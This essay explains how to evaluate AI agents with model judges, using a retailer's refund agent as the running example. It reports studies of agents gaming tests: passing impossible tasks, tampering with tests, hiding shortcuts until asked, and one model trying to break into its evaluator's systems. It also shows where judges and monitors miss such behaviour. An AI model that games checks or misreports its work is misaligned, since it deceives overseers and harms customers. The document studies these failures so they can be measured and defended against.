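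The majority vote probably hid some of the bias, because one of the five voters was gpt-oss-120B, a relative of GPT-5. Without that vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

On IFEval, evaluators showed much more self-preference when asked which of two responses was better than when asked whether each response met each criterion. A rubric therefore gives the retailer some protection, though asking for an overall score reduced self-preference about as much.

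### What if its own work really is better?

The simplest measurements of self-preference can mistake a model's quality for bias. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, used evaluators from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which gave noticeably higher scores to their own companies' models. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality, because those companies' models were strong translators. The remaining gap was small and came mainly from the Google evaluator. But this method detects only biases that differ between the three evaluators, so it would miss a preference they all shared.

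The objection does not hold for LiveCodeBench, where a program had already established that the code was wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also weakens it. The study compared evaluators' preferences with those of people and six control models, and most evaluators favoured responses from their own model or family more than the people or the controls favoured those responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight evaluators on medical answers from newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Neither the quality of the answers nor the order they appeared in explained the bias, though its size depended on the evaluator and on how the researchers measured it.

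### Are more capable models fairer?

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality constant for 20 models. Each model answered 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the answers out of ten. If two answers scored within 0.25 points of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good.

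Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good rival, twice, with the order swapped. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is how often that happened, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often the model picked an arbitrarily chosen answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19%, against 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

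Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had almost no bias. A low bias figure does not always mean that a model judges fairly. Llama 3.2 3B had no measurable bias because it almost never made the same choice when the order changed.

Yang and colleagues found no clear link between bias and the quality of a model's own answers. They also tested whether each model could recognise the better of two clearly unequal answers. Of the 13 that did so at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves, four had a marked bias against themselves, and three were close to neutral. LongCat did best on this test and was the most biased, while Grok-4-Fast did nearly as well with hardly any bias. The researchers write in their introduction that stronger models often have larger biases, but their results better support the weaker claim that capability doesn't guarantee fairness.

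Answers count as "equally good" here if two other models rated them so. Human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs in about 80% of difficult cases. If LongCat's answers had some merit not reflected in those ratings, part of its bias would be a defensible difference in taste.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model most biased against itself in this study, but in Pombal and colleagues' study it was 1.8 times as likely to mark failed tests on its own code as passed. So self-preference doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of each model. Choosing between two pieces of advice is largely a matter of taste, whereas checking code requires the evaluator to find a mistake, which is harder if it would have made the same mistake.

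### Where the preference might come from

The idea that recognition causes the bias goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). As later papers describe it, models could tell their own text from other text, and those better at this also showed more self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine models to guess whether each piece of work was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when models recognised their own code and 0.72 when they did not. The difference was much smaller on IFEval. Recognition may cause the leniency, but code that is typical of a model could also be both easier for it to recognise and more likely to contain its usual mistakes.

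Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't remove the bias, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that explicitly knowing the author did not explain it. The style of the text may be enough to trigger it.

Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed familiarity as another explanation. Evaluators may prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing only the most predictable quarter of outputs. The ratio remained at 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, but fell below 1 on IFEval. Familiarity may contribute, but it can't account for the whole effect on code.

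An evaluator from a different company could still be a close relative of the agent, because developers sometimes train one model on text that another has written. According to Pombal and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators can favour models trained on the evaluators' output. The retailer would have no easy way to find out whether its agent had been trained on its evaluator's output.

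More deliberation doesn't reliably help. With a higher reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1 to 1.6. Yang and colleagues had four self-favouring models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

### The same mistake twice

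A perfectly impartial evaluator can still pass bad work if it shares the agent's misunderstanding. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Counting agreements would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

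$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Unlike simpler measures, this one counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Nine evaluators then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

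Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but the pattern could arise without any preference for similar models. An evaluator without an answer key has to rely on its own judgement, so it will pass a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. The same applies to LiveCodeBench. If GPT-5 misreads a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it, it will pass its own faulty code but catch the failures of models that made different mistakes.

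The study also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. These models are now old and the tests were multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current agents. If it does, switching to another company's model as the grader will provide less independence as models improve.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of defects, and a defect gets through only if both miss it. If $m$ is the miss rate and $\rho$ is now the correlation between their misses, then

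$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If the misses are independent, $\rho = 0$ and 4% of defects get past both evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$, or 12%. If the refund agent writes 50 faulty replies a day, one evaluator would let ten through. Adding a second would reduce that to two if the misses were independent, but only to six at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the second evaluator has a 60% chance of missing a defect that the first has missed.

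### Does a panel help?

Having a panel of several evaluators vote reduces favouritism. When Pombal and colleagues replaced individual verdicts on LiveCodeBench with a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the reductions were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The quality of the panel's members mattered more than the number of families they came from.

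Voting works less well against shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had already given their answers, and the majority counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

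$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of evaluators and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. Nine evaluators were worth about two independent ones. As long as the correlation stays at 0.39, even an endless supply of similar models would never be worth more than 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentences, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best single member was 71.8% accurate. The sentences were often ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Clearer criteria might make the models' errors less correlated.

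Other tasks have given similar results, however. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels in online shops, 21 evaluator set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten evaluators were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

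The *SynthAVE* correlations give a rough estimate of how much changing model family helps. If two evaluators each miss 20% of defects, as in the earlier example, about 12.5% of defects get past both at a correlation of 0.53, and about 9.4% at 0.34. The change is worth making, but 9.4% is still far above the 4% expected if the evaluators' misses were independent. The retailer's figures could differ, because those correlations include wrongful rejections as well as misses.

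### Choosing an evaluator for the refund agent

Few experiments compare the degrees of separation directly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that were produced by a Claude model, probably Opus 4.6, and contained 150 planted errors. Each review's score combined the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that matched one. The same model scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that could be due to chance. But *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, reports that a second pass in the original session scored only 21.7%. Asking an agent to review its work again in the same conversation therefore seems to be a poor use of a review.

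GPT-5.4, from another developer, did not do significantly better than the original model in a fresh session, but it found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored slightly lower than the original model did when reviewing its own work in the same session.

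The evidence is thin. It comes from one author, who could not verify all the records for the original model. The experiment could also understate the danger of self-review, because the errors were planted and may not be the ones that model tends to make by itself.

For the replies that need a model evaluator, the retailer should probably use a capable model from another developer and not show it the agent's reasoning. A weak model would be a poor choice even if it came from another developer, and a panel of nine would cost about nine times as much for perhaps one more independent opinion. The payment criteria don't need these precautions, because they can be checked with a query to the payment provider's records, which shares no training with the agent. But if the agent's model writes the query, its misreading of the policy could end up in the code.

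No evaluator model is guaranteed to count the bank's working days correctly. A program can calculate the date and put it in the message so that neither model has to count them.

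## How can work satisfy the evaluator without meeting the need?

An evaluator can apply its criterion correctly and still accept work that leaves the customer no better off. Suppose the retailer judges its refund agent by how many tickets it closes. The agent can close a ticket after paying the customer, explaining a correct refusal, or doing nothing.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Staff normally close a ticket when they have dealt with the customer, so the number of closed tickets is a fair guide to how many customers got help. Once the retailer rewards closures, any way of closing a ticket becomes attractive, even if it doesn't help the customer. The number becomes a less reliable guide as the retailer pushes harder for closures.

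The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose the engineers try several versions of its instructions and keep the one that closes the most tickets. With one version, the agent closes 900 of the day's 1,000 requests and handles all 900 properly. With another, it asks every customer for a photograph and closes the request if none arrives within a day. It closes 970 requests, but 120 of those customers had a valid claim and gave up. The engineers keep the second version because it closes 70 more tickets, even though it properly serves 50 fewer people. The more versions they try, the more likely they are to find one like it. Training can do the same on a larger scale. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who measured the effect in four settings in 2022 found that stronger optimisation could raise the score while making performance on the intended goal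 worse.

Bad work can pass because the criterion omits something that matters, because the agent exploits a flaw in the check, or because the agent resubmits the work until it gets a lenient verdict. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which one happened.

### What the criterion leaves out

τ-bench's database check omits a good deal of what an airline or a shop would care about. When Cao and colleagues found violations in 27–78% of its reported successes, they called these runs "corrupt successes", because the records ended up right although the agent had broken a rule or misinformed the customer. (In a false success, by contrast, the work itself has failed and only the agent's claim is favourable.) The agents didn't need to know about the database check for this to happen. Mistral Large 3, for example, got refund sums wrong and invented flight details in conversations that the benchmark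 passed.

The share of corrupt successes was about 27% for GPT-5, 38–56% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 76–78% for Mistral. These differences were large enough to reverse a ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral beat Kimi by 68% to 61% on the benchmark's own score but lost by 16% to 27% when a violation counted as a failure. A retailer that cared about its policy would have picked the wrong agent if it had chosen between them using the published scores.

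Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline runs that GPT-5, their evaluator, had flagged, and confirmed 94–95% of them. They read only flagged runs, so this doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The method also counts every violation equally, so giving a customer a slightly wrong account of the baggage rules counts the same as changing a booking the agent had no right to change.

### Passing a test that correct work would fail

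Exploitation is harder to establish, since an honest solution and a shortcut can both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tasks that no correct solution can pass. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming exercises, and SWE-bench, a set of changes to real software projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the specification, either by changing one expected answer ("one-off" tasks) or by adding a check that contradicted an existing one ("conflicting" tasks).

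The equivalent for refunds would be a policy that forbids refunds after 30 days and a test that passes only if the agent issues a refund on day 40. An agent that follows the policy fails the test, so a pass shows that the agent put the test ahead of the policy. ImpossibleBench instructed agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

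Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench half on newer models from Anthropic:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

These rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's, because Ghosh used different instructions and gave the agents tools. The two low figures also don't show that the problem has gone away, because Ghosh didn't run the SWE-bench half, where the 2025 models cheated most.

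*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused that half but left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken in other ways, such as failing to compile. Phan and colleagues also object that contradictory tests can lead an agent to make a repair and say so, which isn't obviously cheating.

Their own benchmark uses tasks that look achievable. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work but leaves an opportunity to cheat, such as access to a competitor's finished document. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating rate ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Rates for a single model varied just as much between kinds of task. Astra attempted to cheat in 90% of the mathematical research episodes and in none of the software engineering tasks. Because the tasks are designed to tempt agents,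 these figures don't predict how often a refund agent would cheat. But they suggest that an agent's good record in coding is weak evidence of how it will handle refunds.

More capable models tended to cheat more in ImpossibleBench. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear link between capability and cheating, although every model it covered attempted to cheat some of the time. AISI thinks training methods matter more than capability. It also describes a misconfigured task that no agent could solve. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by attempting to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. A retailer whose criteria contradict each other could unknowingly create the same sort of pressure.

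Agents sometimes disclose their shortcuts when asked afterwards. In Ghosh's study, the agents disclosed all 55 of their shortcuts when asked for a final report, although Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 before that. In AISI's study, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Ghosh's agents had taken a simple shortcut in a very short program, which may be easier to recognise and describe. Requesting a final report takes little effort, so the retailer might as well do it, but a report that mentions no shortcuts is only weak evidence that the agent took none.

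### Trying until something passes

A loop that returns work gives a lenient evaluator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a draft reply contains a defect, and in each round there is a probability $q$ that the evaluator passes it anyway. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of a false pass within $n$ rounds is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If the evaluator misses one defect in ten on a single reading ($q = 10\%$), the share that gets through is 27% within three rounds, the default limit in Anthropic's Outcomes loop, and 88% within 20, the highest limit a developer can set there. If the refund agent writes 50 defective replies a day, about 14 would reach customers with the three-round limit and 44 with the 20-round limit.

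This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs the defect, that the evaluator's chance of missing it stays at 10% however often it has caught it before, and that the first pass ends the loop. The first assumption is harsh, because the point of returning work is to get it repaired. If the agent repairs the defect with probability $r$ after each return, and the evaluator always accepts a repaired draft, then

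$$P = q\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[(1-q)(1-r)\big]^t$$

The second assumption is also doubtful, since an evaluator that detects a wrong date once will probably detect it again. The table shows how much the answer changes with these assumptions. The average chance of a false pass on the first reading is 10% in every row.

| Assumption | Within 3 rounds | Within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs, independent verdicts | 27% | 88% |
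| The agent repairs the defect after 10% of returns | 25% | 52% |
| The agent repairs it after 50% of returns | 17% | 18% |
| No repairs; half of defects have a 20% chance of passing each round, the rest none | 24% | 49% |
| No repairs; the evaluator always gives the same draft the same verdict | 10% | 10% |

A high limit on rounds is dangerous if feedback seldom leads to a repair, but the limit hardly matters if feedback usually does. Correlated verdicts reduce the risk in a loop, because a single lenient verdict is enough to let a defect through. They increased the risk when two evaluators both had to miss the defect.

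Feedback can also make a false pass more likely. An agent that learns which sentence the evaluator disliked may reword it and leave the mistake in place. If the chance of a false pass is 10% in the first round, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, about half of the defective drafts will pass within three rounds.

Experiments have measured a slightly different effect of repeated attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Their tests were code, so lucky passes from a lenient evaluator can't explain the increase. They suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Ghosh's runs don't fit that explanation well. In 16 of the 55 cases the agent wrote the shortcut into its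 first version, before running any test, and more failures in a row did not make cheating more likely. But Ghosh planned this analysis only after the runs, and the tasks were small enough for an agent to see the contradiction at once. The figures for a lenient model evaluator are still only calculations, so the retailer would have to measure its own $q$ and $r$.

It can reduce the risk without knowing them, for example by requiring a second, fresh evaluator to confirm each pass. If the two verdicts were independent, this would cut the 10% to 1% and the 88% to 18%. But if each evaluator also wrongly returns 5% of good replies, the two together would return nearly 10% of them.

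Letting the agent stop can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents did slightly worse on ordinary tasks, presumably because they sometimes gave up on work they could have done. At the retailer, a clerk would have to handle every flagged request.

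### What the other defences cost

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to cheat. When Ghosh added one sentence forbidding the shortcut, Sonnet's passes on 60 impossible tasks fell from 22 to 1. The sentence "This session is recorded." reduced them to 6. Neither sentence measurably affected honest work, though 30 ordinary tasks were too few to reveal a small loss. Instructions worked less well in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Telling agents to work validly reduced cheating by only about six percentage points, from a rate above 50%. Phan and colleagues found that reminders could help a lot, but one of them made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. The retailer should include such a sentence and assume that it will sometimes fail.

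Keeping the checks where the agent can't edit them is more dependable. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only stopped agents from tampering with them and left honest performance intact, though other shortcuts still worked. Ghosh went further and recorded every action in a log the agent couldn't reach. In three of Sonnet's runs, the log showed that the agent had interfered with a test, though the finished files contained no trace of it. At the retailer, the agent shouldn't be able to change the approval limit, the rule for closing a ticket or the log of its own actions. Someone has to build and maintain this separation, and an agent that finds a real fault in a check must wait for a person to fix it.

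Sometimes it is better to remove the opportunity to cheat than to rely on detecting it. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild programs from scratch, blocks internet access because cheating was frequent and the methods for detecting it were unreliable. The block also stops agents that wouldn't cheat from looking up useful information.

Hiding the test cases cut cheating on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell. An agent that can't see the tests loses useful feedback. The retailer could tell the agent the whole policy and reserve 50 past requests for testing, which nobody would use when adjusting the agent's instructions. Each time the engineers look at the results and change something, the agent fits these hidden cases a little better and they become a less reliable check, so the clerks must keep supplying new ones.

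Outcome checks measure more directly whether the need was met. Instead of counting closed tickets, the retailer can check whether the payment arrived and whether the customer had to write again within two weeks. These checks come too late to stop a bad refund, and they require joining records from several systems. They can also become targets, since an agent could reduce repeat messages by making it harder for customers to write again.

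Of these defences, only reviewing work that has already passed can reveal a problem nobody thought to check for. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says the extra verification slows down its results. Models can do some of the reading. In Ghosh's study, a model evaluator caught all 55 shortcuts, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. The model evaluators that Zhong and colleagues tried in 2025 caught 86–89% of shortcuts on the short exercises, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where some accepted an agent's plausible excuse.

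Bad passes can be rare enough that a small sample contains none. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) puts the rate of "unearned passes" on SWE-bench Pro at 27.9% for GPT-5.1 Codex and 4.2% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. It found none in 49 cases for each of two Claude models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. If 3% of the refund agent's passes were bad, a clerk who read 50 passes a day, at three minutes each, would spend two and a half hours and still find no bad ones on about one day in five.

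### Who decides whether a pass counts?

When a reviewer finds that an agent passed by taking a shortcut, someone must decide how to record the run. METR (2026) faced this question in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected more cheating under this definition in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

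The retailer could face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent handles 900 of 1,000 test requests properly, passes 60 by taking a shortcut and fails 40.

| How the evaluator's owner treats cheating | Retailer's pass rate | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 90.0% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leaves those runs out | 95.7% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
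| As success | 96.0% | Over 270 hours |

The same runs gave a time horizon of about a day and a half of office work or more than six weeks, depending on how METR treated cheating. The estimates are so far apart partly because leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

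None of these treatments is quite right for measuring ability, because a model that took a shortcut might or might not have managed the task without it. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. The retailer's decision is easier because it needs to know what the agent did with the customer's request, not what it could have done, so the run failed if the shortcut left the requirement unmet.

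The difficult cases are those in which people disagree about whether the agent took a shortcut, as with Claude Opus 4.5's flight upgrade. With a required pass rate of 95%, whether the retailer's agent goes into service would depend on how 60 such cases were scored. The retailer should therefore choose its rule for scoring them before anyone knows how that rule would affect the result.

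## How is an automated evaluator tested against human judgement?

The evaluator makes mistakes however the retailer decides to score shortcuts. To find out how many, the retailer has to compare the evaluator's scores with the verdicts of qualified people on the same refunds.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, asks for little when the evaluator is a code check. A few cases that should pass and a few that should fail may be enough for a simple rule. For a model evaluator, it recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure.

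### Drawing and labelling the sample

A random sample contains few failures. If the agent mishandles 3% of refunds, the clerks would have to read more than 1,300 to find 40 bad ones. *Validate Evaluator*, a skills.sh checklist for this procedure, therefore sets a target of about 50 good and 50 bad cases, even when bad ones are rare. The retailer can find more bad cases among complaints, gifts, clearance items, refunds close to $100 and work the evaluator has returned.

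Choosing test cases by the evaluator's own verdicts can distort the result. Suppose the evaluator has passed 800 of 1,000 refunds and returned 200, and clerks label 100 from each group. They find 14 bad refunds among the passed ones and 82 among the returned ones, so the evaluator seems to have caught 82 of 96, or 85%. But each passed refund in the sample represents eight, and each returned refund represents two. Scaling up to all 1,000 refunds gives about 164 bad refunds caught and 112 missed, so the evaluator caught only 59%. If the retailer had taken all its bad cases from the returned group, the evaluator would have seemed to catch every one.

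The clerks should label the cases before they see the evaluator's verdicts. For the earlier stage of working out how a product fails, hamel.dev's guide similarly recommends annotating at least 30 cases before a model suggests any problems, because early suggestions can bias people's judgement. The clerks also need the payment records. If they read only the transcript, they will miss the same reversed payments as the evaluator, and the two will agree on wrong verdicts.

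Next, someone compares the verdicts, reads the cases where they differ and revises the rubric. The revised rubric needs testing on cases that played no part in the revision, because it may fit only the quirks of the first batch. RAND, an American research organisation, tried automatic methods of improving an evaluator's instructions and found that they often added noise or overfitted the tuning data. hamel.dev suggests using 10–20% of the labelled cases as possible examples in the evaluator's instructions, 40–45% for revising those instructions, and the rest for one final test.

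RAND also found that splitting the criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to use a separate model evaluator for each aspect of the work, although the two may not have meant quite the same thing by splitting. The retailer can try both designs on its own labelled refunds and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared its evaluator, GPT-5.4-mini, with several human graders. Human labels don't show whether an evaluator would give the same verdict twice, so it also ran the evaluator three times on the same answers. It then tried five other models as the evaluator.

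The retailer has to repeat the test when something changes. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software company's write-up of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, recommends recalibrating whenever the evaluator's model or the mix of tasks changes, and keeping the model, prompt, rubric and output format together as one version. If the retailer switched to a newer evaluator model in March, the refund agent's score could rise or fall that month even if the agent hadn't changed. A revised rubric also makes a new version, and the old error rates may not apply to it.

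### Why plain agreement misleads

The simplest measure is how often the evaluator and the clerks agree. When most work is good, an evaluator can score well on this measure by passing everything. If 950 of 1,000 refunds are good, an evaluator that passes them all agrees with the clerks on those 950 and catches none of the 50 bad ones.

AI Eval's *Trusting your judges*, the documentation for an evaluation tool, therefore reports two rates:

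- the share of good work that the evaluator passes, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate
- the share of bad work that the evaluator fails, also called specificity or the true negative rate

A third measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for chance agreement in the same way as Goel and colleagues' measure of how alike models' mistakes are:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the evaluator and the clerks each kept their usual pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

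| Evaluator | Good work in the sample | Good work passed | Bad work failed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 95% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| Useful but lenient | 95% | 95% | 60% | 93% | 0.44 |
| The same lenient evaluator | 73% | 95% | 60% | 85% | 0.60 |

Plain agreement ranks the useless evaluator first. Kappa corrects that, but it also depends on how common bad work is. In the last two rows, the lenient evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, yet its kappa drops from 0.60 to 0.44 because bad work is rarer. Kappa is reasonable for comparing two evaluators on one sample, but a retailer that tracked it from month to month could mistake an improvement in the agent for a decline in the evaluator.

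There is no settled pass mark for the two rates. AI Eval and skills.sh's checklist both set a target of 90% for each, while *Validation*, another checklist, only requires them to exceed 70%. These are rules of thumb, and the retailer would do better to work out what each kind of mistake costs it and to allow for the uncertainty of a small test. An evaluator that correctly fails 36 of 40 bad refunds meets the 90% target, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 77%.

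### Estimating how much of the work is good

Once the retailer knows the two rates, it can correct the evaluator's pass rate on refunds that nobody has labelled. The evaluator passes most of the good work and some of the bad, so its pass rate $p$ is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of good work, $q_1$ is the share of good work passed and $q_0$ is the share of bad work failed. Solving for $\theta$ gives

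$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model evaluators.

Suppose that on Monday the evaluator passes 800 of 1,000 refunds, and that earlier labelling put its rates at 95% and 60%. The true success rate is then

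$$\frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 73\%$$

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good refunds | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Bad refunds | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

About 109 of the 800 accepted refunds are bad, or roughly one in seven. The formula doesn't identify which ones or help the customers affected, but it gives the manager a reason to make the evaluator stricter or have someone read accepted cases.

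With these two rates, the uncorrected pass rate overstates success when the agent is right less than about 89% of the time, as in this example, and understates it above that point. If the agent handled 97% of refunds correctly, the evaluator would pass only about 93%, because the good refunds it wrongly returned would outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passed.

### The uncertainty from a small sample

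The 95% and 60% are estimates too. If they come from 40 good and 40 bad refunds, the evaluator passed 38 of the good ones and failed 24 of the bad ones. With a sample that small, the true share of bad refunds it fails could plausibly be as low as 45% or as high as 74%. About 206 of Monday's accepted refunds would be bad at 45%, and about 56 at 74%.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

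$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of refunds the evaluator judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good refunds the clerks labelled. For Monday's refunds, this gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 85%. Their adjustment for small samples moves it to 61% to 89%. A manager who had asked whether the agent was right at least 80% of the time still wouldn't know.

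Running the evaluator on a million refunds instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin of error only from 12.5 percentage points to 11.7, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 80 labelled cases. Labelling 400 good and 400 bad cases would narrow the interval to about 67% to 79%. Labelling equal numbers isn't always the best use of the clerks' time, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the evaluator's error rates on those to decide which kind to label more of.

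They also point out that an evaluator is sometimes not worth using for a single estimate of how well an agent is doing. In the refund example, if the clerks labelled 80 refunds chosen at random and ignored the evaluator, their estimate would have a margin of about 9.8 points, compared with 12.5 points using 1,000 automated verdicts. The retailer still needs the evaluator to decide individual cases, and it can use the same two rates again on Tuesday without any new labels.

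### Can the same error rates serve for another agent?

Reusing the rates is safe only if they stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad work changes, provided the evaluator's verdict depends only on whether the work is good, and not on its style or which model did it. This condition is hard to meet because confident language and self-preference bias can both affect an evaluator.

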